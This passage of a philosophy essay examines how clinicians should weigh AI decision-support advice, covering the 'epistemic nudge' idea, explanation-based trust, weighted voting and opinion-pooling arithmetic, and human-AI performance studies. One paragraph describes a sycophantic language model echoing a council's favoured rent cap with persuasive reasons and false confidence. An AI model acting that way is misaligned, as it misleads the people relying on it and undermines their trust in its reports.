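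She also thinks that AI systems fail to connect the things they have learned. She uses Georgi Gardiner's case of Markus, who believes things at random and doesn't care whether they are true, but an omnipotent being makes sure that they all are. Gardiner holds that Markus still lacks understanding, because he never reflects on his beliefs and none of them serves as a reason for another.

Hirmiz gives two medical examples of how these systems can go wrong. In one, Dan has chronic pain, and a system that compares him with similar patients recommends opioids. But he has recently watched a close friend struggle with addiction and is afraid of becoming dependent. Even if developers trained the system to take such fears into account, she argues, it wouldn't understand how Dan's fear is connected to the prescription or why it matters. In the other, a system treats a trans woman's high oestrogen level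 as a symptom and recommends lowering it, although she has chosen to take oestrogen. A clinician would notice that this advice doesn't fit what else she knows about the patient. Hirmiz grants that more training data might eventually cover such cases, but she expects systems to keep failing on rare ones without detecting their mistakes.

Hirmiz's objections to calling AI systems peers rest on Kelly's definition, which requires equal familiarity with the evidence and equal epistemic virtues. A system has access to far more data than a clinician could keep track of, so the two aren't equally familiar with the evidence. An opaque system also doesn't form arguments from the evidence as a colleague would. The philosopher Axel Gelfert suggests that peers should also be equally aware of the limits of their knowledge. A doctor who realises she doesn't know something can investigate further, but Hirmiz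 thinks AI systems have no such awareness, and cites the falsehoods that ChatGPT presents as fact.

Hirmiz also rejects the remaining rank, inferior, partly because the system has an advantage in data and partly because an adviser that clinicians always overruled would be practically worthless.

The second of these reasons understates how informative an inferior's opinion can be. Suppose a doctor is right in 80% of cases and a classifier in 70%, their errors are unrelated, and the patient has a 50% chance of having the disease before either gives an answer. If they agree, the doctor's confidence in her answer should rise from 80% to 90%. If they disagree, it should fall to 63%, so she should still prefer her own answer but may have reason to order another test. Priest also holds that some disagreements with epistemic inferiors are informative. A system can therefore be useful to a hospital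 even if it is less accurate than the doctors, so some support systems may simply be inferiors.

### What an epistemic nudge is

Hirmiz defines an epistemic nudge as a non-peer agent or entity that is superior to you in some important ways and inferior in others. She thinks you should pay attention to it without deferring to it completely. She compares it to a urine test for drugs, which clinicians use while keeping in mind that it can give false positives and false negatives.

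Hirmiz uses "nudge" to mean something that gives clinicians a reason to think again, which she says is entirely different from other uses of the term. In behavioural economics, a nudge steers people's choices without taking any options away, as when a cafeteria puts fruit at eye level. *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging* (2021) concerns attempts to influence beliefs. It argues that, at least in some cases, such nudging bypasses reasoning altogether but can still result in justified beliefs.

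The same software can nudge people in both senses. If a hospital's program displays the classifier's "yes" and also fills in the order form for treatment, it gives the doctor a result to think about and a default that makes it easier to order treatment without thinking. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, describes a related dilemma. Complex decisions may overwhelm people and deprive them of agency, but if they rely on an AI system, whoever controls how it presents their options may compromise their autonomy.

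### The rule of nudge

Hirmiz proposes the rule of nudge to replace Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement, which requires physicians to consult a colleague when an AI system's output conflicts with their judgment. She doubts that a colleague can help when the system has detected something no human can. She also objects that the rule of disagreement treats life-or-death decisions the same as those whose worst outcome is a minor, reversible side effect.

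Under the rule of nudge, a system's agreement may count as a second opinion, so the clinician needs no further support for her diagnosis. If the system disagrees, she may neither adopt its recommendation automatically nor ignore it. She must take seriously the possibility that it is her superior in this case, without assuming that it is. What she should do then depends on the circumstances. Hirmiz gives three examples:

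- The clinician consults a colleague, who agrees with her. They report the system's recommendation to the scientific and medical communities for further research.
- In a high-risk case, she consults several experts, uses explanation software to look for a possible reason for the output, and reports the recommendation.
- Her own plan is very unlikely to work, and there is no alternative that anyone can explain. The system's recommendation seems to have some merit and could do only slight, reversible harm, so she uses it.

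Hirmiz considers the reports important because she thinks medical knowledge will stop growing if doctors accept unexplained recommendations that nobody investigates. She doesn't consider the last example deference, because the clinician uses her own judgment to decide whether the recommendation is worth trying.

The rule makes sense for a clinician who can't tell why she and the system disagree. The system may have detected something that medicine doesn't yet recognise, or it may have malfunctioned. Both answers may also be reasonable, for example if a new disease shares some symptoms with one known disease and some with another. She could therefore be wrong to obey the system automatically or to dismiss it automatically.

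The rule's treatment of agreement is harder to defend. Jongsma and Sand argue that a doctor and an opaque system may agree only by coincidence. Hirmiz replies that it would make no sense for a couple who both prefer a red velvet wedding cake to order a different one just because one likes its sweetness and the other its texture. But the couple's shared preference makes the red velvet the right choice, whereas agreement between a doctor and a classifier doesn't make a diagnosis correct.

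Hirmiz has a better argument about the burden of proof. If her uncle casually confirmed that her parents were her birth parents, she wouldn't ask him for evidence, but she would if he denied it. This explains why disagreements need more justification than agreements, but it doesn't follow that agreements need no checking. She criticises the rule of disagreement for ignoring the stakes, yet her own rule treats an agreed diagnosis the same way in a life-or-death case as in a trivial one.

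### Does a lack of understanding affect rank?

Hirmiz quotes Elga's definition of a superior, which depends only on who is likely to be right in a disagreement, but denies that AI systems are superiors because they lack understanding. Elga remarks that it would be odd to call a friend your peer, however intelligent and well-informed, if you thought she was more likely than you to be wrong when you disagreed. It would be equally odd to deny that a source was your superior merely because it lacked an intellectual virtue, if you expected it to be right.

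Gardiner's case of Markus supports Elga's approach better than Hirmiz's. Markus has no understanding, but all his beliefs are true. A doctor who knew about the omnipotent being would be foolish to prefer her own diagnosis to Markus's. The case may show that understanding has value beyond true belief, but not that people who lack understanding give bad advice.

Real AI systems make mistakes because no omnipotent being prevents them, so understanding still matters as evidence of how often they will be right. A doctor who understands how hormones work can reason about a patient unlike any she has seen before. If a system can't do this, we should expect it to make more mistakes with unusual patients, as in the oestrogen example. That would be a reason to rank it below a doctor for those patients, but it could still be her superior for ordinary ones.

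Dan's case is mainly about missing information. An excellent pain specialist who didn't know about Dan's fear might also recommend opioids. If someone tells the system about the fear and it recommends a suitable alternative, Dan gets the right treatment whether or not the system understands his fear. Hirmiz could reply that a system without understanding might use the information badly, perhaps by treating the fear like an allergy. But that is a prediction about the system's errors, which a hospital could test on old cases.

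### A new category, or a rank for each question?

Most advisers are better than you in some ways and worse in others. A radiologist is better than a family doctor at reading films, but she may never have met the patient. By Hirmiz's definition, she would also be an epistemic nudge, but the family doctor doesn't need a new category for her. He can rank her above himself on what the film shows and below himself on what the patient wants.

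Doctors can divide up a system's recommendation in the same way. A system with thousands of patient records may be superior to Dan's doctor at predicting how well opioids would relieve his pain, but the doctor can find out how much he fears addiction simply by asking him.

Hirmiz could object that somebody still has to decide what to prescribe, and that the system is both better and worse than the doctor at deciding this. However, the system's strengths and weaknesses together give its recommendation some probability of being right, even if nobody knows what that probability is. The rule of nudge also depends on this probability, since a clinician who follows the rule has to consider whether the system might be her superior in the particular case.

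The new category is therefore most useful when people don't know how a system ranks. If a hospital has just bought a classifier and has no results for different types of patients, it can reasonably tell its doctors to take the output seriously without obeying it. Once it has two years of records, the hospital should be able to give them more precise advice, for example that the classifier is usually right about small tumours but often wrong about patients with scarred lungs.

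Pozzi and colleagues argue that we should stop asking who has epistemic authority in a disagreement. They follow Keren in defining an authority as someone who gives you a reason to disregard other evidence, and they point out that doctors usually have to combine an AI system's output with other evidence. This is a good objection to preemption. But to combine the evidence properly, doctors still need to estimate how likely the system is to be right, and ranking the system in Elga's sense requires only that estimate.

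### Quasi-partners

Dorsch and Moll ask what kind of explanation would make people trust an AI decision-support system enough to use it. People sometimes reject a system's advice even though they know it contains crucial information. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their users but doesn't specify which explanations would be enough for someone with no training in machine learning.

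Dorsch and Moll reject three existing answers. The first is to explain how the system produces its outputs, but this would require users to have a developer's expertise, and people already trust many machines without knowing how they work. The second is to explain when the system makes mistakes. They object that drivers rely on their cars without knowing the technical conditions under which the engine won't start. The third is to make the system seem human. This may increase trust, but possibly by exploiting biases such as people's tendency to trust whatever looks and talks like them.

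Their own theory has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI decision-support systems are epistemic quasi-partners, which make unique and expert contributions to a decision but lack the social responsibility of genuine partners.
2. People perceive epistemic partners, whether genuine or quasi, as epistemically trustworthy if those partners engage in sound epistemic practices when explaining their decisions.
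3. People will therefore perceive AI decision-support systems as epistemically trustworthy if developers design them to engage in such practices.

"Quasi" means "as though". Dorsch and Moll accept that AI systems are tools and that the partnership is a fiction, but they think the fiction is useful because it helps developers work out how a system should explain its recommendations.

They illustrate it with two hikers who reach a crossroads in difficult mountains. You have long experience of the terrain but no technical expertise. Your partner is an expert in navigation technology but doesn't know the terrain. You disagree about which path to take, and Dorsch and Moll ask what you would need to hear before changing your mind. They list three things:

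- *Reasons:* why your partner chose that path, so that you can judge whether the evidence supports the choice.
- *Counterfactuals:* how the choice would change if the circumstances were different.
- *Confidence:* how sure your partner is, preferably including how sure he would be in those different circumstances.

A system that met these demands might report to the hospital board that it recommends a biopsy with 90% confidence because the shadow on the film has an irregular edge. It would also report that if the edge were smooth, its confidence would fall to 35% and it would recommend a second scan in six months instead.

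The hikers' case shows why such information is useful, but you may not always need it. If your partner's device had picked the right path at 19 of the last 20 crossroads, you might reasonably follow it without an explanation. Reasons help most when they let you apply knowledge that only you have. Suppose your partner chose the left path because his map shows a bridge, and you know that a flood destroyed the bridge last spring. Once he tells you his reason, you can both see that the device is wrong.

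Dorsch and Moll admit that their approach works only if the system's predictions can be explained in human terms and it gives reliable confidence scores. Their evidence comes mainly from experiments in which people predicted strangers' incomes with a program's help, and they leave other tasks and systems to future work. They also don't fully defend the partnership fiction.

The need for explanations in human terms is a serious limit in medicine. If a classifier detects a tumour from a pattern too faint for the human eye, there may be no explanation that a doctor would recognise. The problem can get worse when a system processes more types of evidence because, as Pozzi and colleagues point out, it becomes harder for a doctor to tell how much weight each type received.

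### When a system gives reasons

Hirmiz says that disagreements would be much easier to handle if the system explained its recommendations. A clinician could change her mind if the explanation revealed evidence she didn't have, or discount the recommendation if it rested on an error. Her argument is therefore strongest for systems that return only a label. A language model can write that Dan's fear makes opioids a poor choice and suggest an alternative, which at least looks like connecting one fact with another.

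Written reasons don't remove the problem, because they may not be what produced the answer. Pozzi and colleagues cite research indicating that explanations can give people a false sense of justification. A doctor can check some of what the model writes, such as whether the shadow is there. She can also change one fact in the patient's file and run the model again, which can be more informative than asking for an explanation. If the model still recommends a biopsy after she removes the finding given in the explanation, that finding probably wasn't essential to the recommendation.

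Developers can also partly address Hirmiz's worry that AI systems are unaware of their own ignorance. Bioethics Today suggests that systems should display the uncertainty of their predictions, tell users when a patient's data are missing, and mark a "scope boundary" where a recommendation also depends on the patient's own experience. In Dan's case, the system could display a note that it has no information about his attitude to opioids. A system doesn't need self-awareness to do this, but it has to show the warnings in the right cases. Bioethics Today adds that too much caution about a nearly certain result can also mislead doctors. Existing models have had trouble judging when caution is needed, as their confident errors on the second version of Radiology's Last Exam showed.

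### Is it safe to increase trust with a fiction?

Dorsch and Moll begin with calibrated trust, which means following a system when it is right but not when it is wrong. For brevity, they then focus on how trustworthy people perceive the system to be. Researchers can measure this by the switch percentage, which is how often people replace their own answer with the system's. But an explanation can make people switch more often without helping them tell good outputs from bad ones.

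Suppose one of the hospital board's doctors is right in 80% of cases and the hospital's classifier is right in 90%. If their errors are independent, they disagree in 26 of every 100 cases, and the classifier is right in 18 of those. The table compares what might happen if the classifier's advice came with no explanation, a merely persuasive one, or one that helped the doctor recognise the classifier's mistakes.

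| Explanation | Switches when classifier is right (of 18) | Switches when classifier is wrong (of 8) | Total switches | Correct final decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 4 | 13 | 85 |
| Persuasive | 15 | 7 | 22 | 88 |
| Helpful | 15 | 4 | 19 | 91 |

The persuasive explanation produces the most switches, but the helpful one produces the most correct decisions. The persuasive explanation still leads to better decisions than no explanation, because the classifier is more accurate than the doctor. If the classifier were less accurate than her, the same increase in trust could make her decisions worse. In either case, she would catch fewer of the classifier's mistakes.

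Dorsch and Moll recognise the danger of relying too much on a system. They suggest showing its confidence alongside other explanations, or only after users have made their own predictions. They leave open whether it is unethical to try to increase trust in machines at all.

It also matters whether users know that the partnership is a fiction. In the hikers' case, the human partner speaks in the first person, but Dorsch and Moll's sample message for an AI system begins "The recommendation is". Developers can therefore use the idea of a partner to decide what information the system should provide, without making it sound like a person. This is harder with chatbots, which usually say "I". Bioethics Today warns against presenting AI systems as collaborative partners with virtues of their own.

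Dorsch and Moll also assume that the machine can't lie or intentionally mislead. This is reasonable for a classifier, but less so for a sycophantic language model. If a town council hinted that it favoured a rent cap, such a model might recommend the cap, give persuasive reasons and express high confidence. Councillors who thought of it as a partner could then trust it more, although it had only repeated their own view.

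### How much should people heed the advice?

The advice to heed a system without obeying it rules out only ignoring the system and deferring to it completely. Suppose the classifier returns "yes" and all three doctors on the board say no. One board might consult a colleague, send the patient home and report the output to researchers, while a more worried board might order a biopsy. Both could claim to have followed the rule of nudge. Hirmiz wants to allow such differences because cases vary, but her rule offers little help to a board whose members can't agree on what to do.

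Consulting more experts, as in Hirmiz's high-risk example, may not help either. If a second doctor can't see what the system has detected, several experts may not see it.

Her comparison with urine tests suggests that clinicians need to know how often a positive result is right among their patients. Suppose that 10 out of 100 patients have taken a drug, and that the test is positive for 9 of them and for 9 of the other 90. Half of the positive results are wrong. A clinician who knows this shouldn't accuse a patient of taking the drug because of one positive result, but she has good reason to order a more accurate test. If half of her patients had taken the drug, a positive result would be right about 90% of the time, and she should give it much more weight.

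The rule of nudge doesn't require clinicians to find out such figures. Dorsch and Moll at least ask for the system's confidence. But neither account explains how a board should combine a classifier's 90% confidence in "yes" with the judgments of three doctors who have examined the evidence and still think the answer is no.

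## How much weight the advice deserves: the arithmetic

A board can calculate how to combine a classifier's "yes" with three doctors' "no" if it knows how accurate they all are and how much their errors overlap. The calculation is simplest under four assumptions. The question has only two possible answers, and both are equally likely before anyone gives an opinion. Each party is as accurate about patients who have the disease as about patients who don't. The errors are independent, so one party's mistake about a patient doesn't change the chance that another party is wrong about the same patient.

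### One doctor and the classifier

The single doctor, who is right in 80% of cases, and the classifier, which is right in 90%, disagree in 26% of cases. The classifier is right in 69% of these disagreements (0.18/0.26). When the two agree, their answer is right 97% of the time (0.72/0.74).

Odds make the calculation shorter. The doctor is right four times for every time she is wrong, so her odds are 4 to 1, and the classifier's are 9 to 1. If they disagree, the odds are 9 to 4 in the classifier's favour, which is 69% again. If they agree, their odds multiply to 36 to 1, or 97%.

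The classifier's rank doesn't determine these figures. A classifier that was right in 81% of cases would also be the doctor's superior in Elga's sense, but would be right in only 52% of their disagreements. One that was right in 99% of cases would be right in 96% of its disagreements with the doctor.

It also matters how often the classifier and the doctor are wrong about the same patients. In 100 cases, the classifier makes 10 mistakes and the doctor makes 20, so both could be wrong about anywhere from 0 to 10 patients.

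| Patients both get wrong (of 100) | Disagreements | Classifier right when they disagree | Answer right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 67% | 100% |
| 2 (independent errors) | 26 | 69% | 97% |
| 5 | 20 | 75% | 94% |
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 89% |

As the overlap grows, the doctor has more reason to give way in a disagreement and less reason to feel reassured by an agreement.

The assumption of even prior odds is easier to drop. If only one in ten patients with these symptoms has the disease, the odds start at 1 to 9, and a "yes" from the classifier raises them to 1 to 1. If the doctor then says no, they fall to 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. But she may have said no partly because the disease is rare, in which case the board would be counting its rarity twice.

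### A fact the classifier never received

Odds also show how much evidence the system didn't have should change the board's estimate. Lange's condition on novel evidence leaves this open. Suppose the classifier has returned "yes" from the film alone, so the odds are 9 to 1 that the patient has the disease. The doctor who saw him this morning learned that he once had a lung operation. Among patients with a "yes" from the classifier, such operations are 12 times as common in those without the disease as in those with it. The odds become 9 to 12, which makes the disease 43% likely, so the board should override the classifier.

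To justify this, the fact has to be more than nine times as likely if the classifier is wrong as if it is right. If it were only six times as likely, the odds would be 9 to 6 in favor of "yes", or 60%, and the board should stay with "yes". A mild headache that is equally common in both groups would leave the odds at 9 to 1. The doctors will rarely know the exact ratio, but they may be able to say whether it is closer to two or to twenty.

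Elga describes a similar policy as treating an adviser as a guru, which means believing what the adviser would believe if they also had your evidence. This is hard because you have to know what your evidence means in combination with theirs. If the old operation removed a tumour, a new tumour could be more likely. The board also has to avoid counting the operation twice. If the doctor said no because of it, her answer is not an independent reading of the film.

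### From equal votes to weighted votes

The jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785, applies to voters who decide independently and have the same chance of being right. If that chance is above one half, a majority vote becomes more reliable as voters join, and its accuracy approaches certainty. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, show that if each voter is right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time with three voters, 96.7% with seven, and 99.3% with 13. If each voter's chance is below one half, however, adding voters makes the group less reliable, and a very large group is almost certain to be wrong. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) finds that the theorem's conclusion holds almost surely or almost never, depending on the evidence about the voters'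 competence.

Condorcet's voters are equally accurate, but the classifier is more accurate than the doctors. The economists Nitzan and Paroush found the best rule for unequal voters in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), and Shapley proved the same result independently. Each vote should have a weight proportional to

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the voter's chance of being right and ln is the natural logarithm.

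The formula follows from multiplying odds. Each person who says yes multiplies the odds of the disease by *p*/(1 − *p*), and each person who says no divides them by the same quantity. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the board can add up the weights on each side and adopt the answer with the larger total. No rule can do better under the assumptions, because the answer with the larger total is always the more probable one. A voter who is right half the time has a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong has a negative weight, since his "yes" is evidence for "no".

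Machine-learning researchers know this rule as naive Bayes, as Berend and Kontorovich (2013) note in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) uses the same weights to combine experts' predictions.

Weaker voters can make a group more accurate than its best member. Shapley and Grofman describe a group of five in which two people are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A simple majority vote is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than letting one of the two best people decide alone. With suitable weights, the group is right 92.7% of the time. These weights in effect let the two best people decide when they agree and the other three decide when they don't.

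### The board's verdict

For the hospital board, the formula gives each doctor a weight of ln 4, or 1.39, and the classifier a weight of ln 9, or 2.20. If the classifier's output is "yes" and all three doctors vote "no", "no" wins by 4.16 to 2.20. The odds of disease are then 9 to 64, a probability of 12%. If one doctor agrees with the classifier, "yes" wins by 3.58 to 2.77. That doctor's vote cancels one of the two "no" votes, which leaves one doctor against the classifier and a 69% probability of disease, as before.

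The best rule is therefore to follow the doctors when they are unanimous and the classifier when they are split. The doctors are unanimously right in 51.2% of cases, unanimously wrong in 0.8% and split in 48%. The classifier decides the split cases and is right in 90% of them, which adds 43.2 percentage points. With this rule, the board is right in 94.4% of cases, compared with 90% for the classifier alone and 89.6% for a majority of the doctors.

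The board could skip the logarithms and reach the same verdicts by giving the classifier two votes and each doctor one. As Shapley and Grofman explain, very different weights can amount to the same rule, because all that matters is which combinations of voters win.

Giving the classifier only one vote can produce ties. If the chairman breaks every tie in favour of the side with more doctors, the doctors' majority always prevails, and the board's accuracy stays at 89.6%, the same as without the classifier. Tossing a coin would give 92%, and breaking ties in favour of the side that includes the classifier would give the full 94.4%.

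The board doesn't need to know the classifier's exact accuracy either, because the same voting rule is best anywhere between 80% and about 98.5%. To decide the split cases, the classifier has to be more accurate than a single doctor, so above 80%. To outvote all three doctors, it has to be more accurate than they are when they agree, and under these assumptions they are right in 64 out of every 65 unanimous verdicts, or about 98.5%. Below 80%, the classifier's vote should never change the verdict, although it can still make the doctors more or less confident. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* covers the same spectrum for experts in general, from simple majority rule to the "elitist expert rule".

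The most probable answer may be the wrong one to act on when one kind of error is much worse than the other. When all three doctors say no and the classifier says yes, the patient has a 12% chance of having the disease. If missing the disease is ten times as bad as treating a healthy patient, treatment is worthwhile whenever this chance exceeds one in eleven, or about 9%. The doctors should then treat the patient or order another test, even though he is probably healthy.

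### When the doctors make the same mistakes

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Berend and Kontorovich consider it truly restrictive. The prior odds are less of a problem because a hospital can easily estimate them from its data. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, see a fundamental tension between voters' independence and their competence. In a hospital, the training that makes doctors accurate might also teach them to overlook the same things.

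Errors also overlap because people rely on the same evidence. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that the votes of jurors and of many expert panels depend on shared evidence, which may be misleading. If 5% of films would mislead any competent reader, a board can't get beyond 95% accuracy by asking more people to read the film.

In the extreme case, the three doctors always err together, so they count as one doctor with a weight of 1.39. The board should then follow the classifier, and it will be right 90% of the time. If the board instead gave each doctor a weight of 1.39, the doctors would overrule the classifier in every disagreement, and the board would be right only 80% of the time.

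The doctors might instead share a single judgment, right or wrong, in only a proportion of cases and judge independently in the rest. Once that proportion exceeds about 31%, the board should follow the classifier even when the doctors are unanimous. At that point the doctors are unanimously wrong in nearly 7 cases out of 100, compared with fewer than one if they always judged independently. A hospital can check for this by finding out how often its doctors have been right when they all agreed. If the figure is above 90%, and their errors are unrelated to the classifier's, the doctors should overrule the classifier when they are unanimous.

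When only some voters tend to err together, Shapley and Grofman recommend treating them as a bloc, with one weight based on the bloc's estimated accuracy. If two of the doctors always reach the same verdict and the third judges independently, the board in effect has two doctors and a classifier. If all the doctors say no and the classifier says yes, the doctors should still prevail, but only narrowly, since the odds of disease are 9 to 16, a probability of 36%. The board's overall accuracy falls from 94.4% to 92.8%.

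For numerical estimates, such as the size of a tumour, *Why Are Experts Correlated?* reports a formula for how many independent experts a correlated group is worth. If there are *J* experts and each pair has a correlation of *ρ*, the number is

*J*/(1 + (*J* − 1)*ρ*).

With a correlation of 0.5, three doctors are worth one and a half. Even a hundred doctors would be worth slightly less than two.

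A less accurate newcomer can therefore be more useful than another doctor like those already on the board. If the three doctors always err together, a fourth who shares their errors adds nothing. But a doctor who is right only 75% of the time but errs independently would raise the best achievable accuracy from 90% to 91.5%. *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds* finds a similar trade-off between accuracy and diversity in large forecasting groups. If these doctors labelled the classifier's training films, it may also have learned some of their mistakes, which would make their agreement with it less reassuring.

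Dependence can even make unanimity a bad sign. Shapley and Grofman imagine three voters, one of whom is certain to be wrong, perhaps because an opponent has deceived him, but nobody knows which one. If all three give the same answer, that answer must be wrong.

### Averaging or multiplying

A doctor and a system may also report how confident they are. Suppose the doctor puts the probability that the patient has the disease at 80%, and the system puts it at 10%. Averaging the two figures, which is the most common way to make the equal weight view precise, gives 45%. Multiplying the odds, which are 4 to 1 for the disease and 9 to 1 against it, gives 4 to 9, or about 31%.

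Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, defend multiplying the odds, a rule they call Upco. If the two parties give the claim probabilities of *p* and *q*, both should move to

*pq*/(*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)).

The two methods also give different results when the parties agree. If the doctor is 80% confident of the disease and the system 90%, averaging gives 85%, which is lower than the system's confidence alone. Multiplying gives 97%, which is higher than either party's confidence. Easwaran and colleagues call this synergy and argue that it is often reasonable. They imagine two people who can tell male from female chicks by sight but can't explain how. One is 70% confident that a particular chick is male, and the other is 90% confident. Since they may be responding to different visual cues, each gives the other a reason to be more confident,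 and multiplying gives 95%. A doctor and a classifier who read the same film could be in the same position.

Another drawback of averaging is that the result can depend on the order in which people receive evidence. In the earlier example, the doctor is at 80% and the system at 10%. Suppose the doctor also gets a blood test result that is nine times as likely in patients with the disease as in patients without it. If she averages her opinion with the system's and then updates on the test, she ends up at 88%. If she updates on the test first, she ends up at 54%, although she has learned the same things. Multiplying gives 80% in either order.

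But multiplying works only if the opinions rest on separate evidence. If the doctor and the system both give a probability of 10% merely because one in ten patients has the disease, the correct answer is still 10%, but multiplying their odds of 1 to 9 gives 1 to 81, or about 1%. Easwaran and colleagues show how to modify their rule for shared background knowledge. In this example, dividing the product once by the shared starting odds of 1 to 9 corrects the result.

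The rule works particularly well for opinions about chances, such as how often a drug works. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) credits Dietrich with showing that, for such opinions, multiplying in effect adds the other person's evidence to your own. If one doctor has treated 10 patients with the drug and another has treated 20 different ones, and both started with an open mind, they end up with the opinion that all 30 patients support. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Pooling, Products, and Priors*, also find the method especially suited to these opinions, because it can then give the same result as full Bayesian updating. But if both doctors had treated the same patients, multiplying would count those patients twice. Multiplying is also a poor fit for Kelly's two doctors, who reach 20% and 80% from the same file, if one of them has misread it.

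### Deference and expected accuracy

Accuracy-first epistemology treats accuracy as the only thing that makes one opinion better than another. It usually measures inaccuracy by the Brier score, the square of the distance between a person's confidence and the truth, so a lower score is better. If you are 90% confident that the answer is yes, your score is 0.01 when you are right and 0.81 when you are wrong.

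This approach supports a model of deference in which an authority on a claim is anyone you judge to have a higher expected accuracy on it than you do. Suppose a patient knows nothing about films and the classifier is rightly 90% confident that he is ill. He does best by deferring completely, as preemptionists recommend. Adopting the classifier's 90% gives him an expected score of 0.09, compared with 0.0925 if he moves only to 85% and 0.25 if he suspends judgment at 50%. The model also answers Lackey's suggestion that people could do better by rejecting an authority's judgment when they are certain it is wrong. Someone who could reliably pick out the authority's mistakes would have a higher expected accuracy on those claims, so it would no longer be an authority for her on them.

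People are rarely certain that a source is superior to them, and the model allows for this. Let *a* be the source's confidence in a claim, *s* your own, and *q* the probability that the source is your superior on that claim. Your new confidence should be

*aq* + *s*(1 − *q*).

If the classifier gives the disease a probability of 90%, a doctor gives it 20%, and she is 75% sure that the classifier is superior, she should move to 72.5%. If she is only 50% sure, she should move to 55%, the ordinary average. Her own opinion has no weight only if she is certain that the classifier is superior. The model therefore supports the total evidence view in almost every case, though a layperson's opinion about an expert's field will usually count for very little.

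The value of *q* can also fall after the advice arrives. The patient whose trusted doctor prescribes 4,000 pills may have been 99% sure that the doctor was a good guide to his health, but he should give up that belief, because he was even surer that he shouldn't take that many pills. Similarly, if the classifier reports a tumour in a lung that surgeons removed last year, the board should conclude that something has gone wrong with the classifier or the film.

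The model fits the board's doctors poorly because it assumes that the inferior party has no evidence the superior lacks. A doctor who is right 80% of the time and errs independently of the classifier violates this assumption even if she has seen only the film, since her reading is itself evidence that the classifier didn't use. If she says no, the classifier says yes with 90% confidence, and she defers completely, she will be 90% confident in an answer that is right only 69% of the time. Over such disagreements, her average Brier score would be about 0.256, slightly worse than the 0.25 she would get by suspending judgment and well above the 0.213 she would get at 69% confidence. Complete deference is therefore poor advice for the doctor even if accuracy is all that matters, though it is good advice for the patient.

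### What the board has to measure

All of these formulas need an accuracy figure for the kind of case being decided. The classifier has a weight of 2.20 for ordinary patients, but if it is right only half the time about patients with severely curved spines, its weight for them is zero, and the board should count only the doctors' votes. Such patients are few, so the hospital may have very little data for estimating the classifier's accuracy on them.

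Small samples also cause problems for the weights. If a classifier has been right about all five patients of some type, the formula gives it infinite weight, and it would outvote any number of doctors. Berend and Kontorovich show that when accuracies are unknown, no single rule is best for every possible set of accuracies. For short track records, they study a more cautious weight, the observed accuracy minus one half. In the earlier example, this gives each doctor 0.3 and the classifier 0.4, and the verdicts stay the same. But the cautious weight can't exceed 0.5, so even a classifier with a perfect record couldn't outvote three doctors with a combined weight of 0.9.

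The hospital also has to measure accuracy against the truth, not a doctor's opinion. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models fallible people who have to judge one another's competence. Under its formula, a doctor who is right 80% of the time would estimate the classifier's accuracy at 74%, which is how often the two agree. If the board used 74% for the classifier and the true 80% for each doctor, the classifier's vote would never decide the outcome.

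To estimate how far the doctors' errors overlap, the hospital needs a record of each doctor's verdict before the discussion and of the patient's eventual diagnosis. A board that records only its joint verdict can't tell how independent its three doctors' opinions are. Separate records of 200 cases could be informative, because independent doctors would be unanimously wrong in about 2 of them, compared with about 13 for doctors whose errors overlap just enough that they should defer to the classifier.

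The last requirement is calibrated confidence. As Easwaran and colleagues point out, a person's degree of belief is generally not the same as their reliability, and the same is true of the percentage a classifier displays. Suppose the classifier displays "99%" for this patient, but only nine in ten of its "99%" answers are right. If the board uses the displayed figure, the odds are 99 to 64 in favour of the disease, and the classifier's answer outweighs those of all three doctors. If it uses the correct figure of 90%, the odds are 9 to 64, and the doctors' "no" is about seven times as likely to be right as the classifier's "yes".

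## How people perform when an AI system advises them

Formulas for combining opinions specify how much weight advice deserves, but people must also be able to give it that weight. Experiments on this usually compare how well people do alone, how well the system does alone, and how well people do with the system's advice. People can do better with advice than without it and still do worse than the system. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) uses the word "complementarity" for pairs that, on a particular set of cases, make smaller errors than either the person or the system would alone. So a doctor and a classifier could be complementary on blurred films but not on sharp ones.

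Complementarity is hard to achieve. To do better than the classifier, a doctor on the hospital board has to recognise some of the 8 cases in 100 where she is right and it is wrong. Experiments on human-AI pairs largely measure how well people do this.

### Are people and AI systems better together?

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with kinds of AI that predate chatbots. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. People with AI advice did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

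The average combines two opposite results. People advised by a system did worse than the system alone when the system was better at the task (*g* = −0.54), but did better than either the people or the system alone when people were better at it (*g* = 0.46). Two experiments with the same design and the same pool of paid online workers show both results. The system was right 73% of the time in each. People could spot fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the system's advice, four points short of the system alone. They could identify birds 81% of the time alone and 90% with advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the system, but the experiments didn't measure that ability separately.

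The hotel review results fit Raz's argument for preemption well. Participants did barely better than chance, so they were unlikely to spot the system's mistakes and would have done best by always following it. The bird experiment counts against Hirmiz's claim that an adviser ranked as an inferior would be practically worthless. The system was less accurate than the people it advised, yet its advice removed nearly half of their mistakes.

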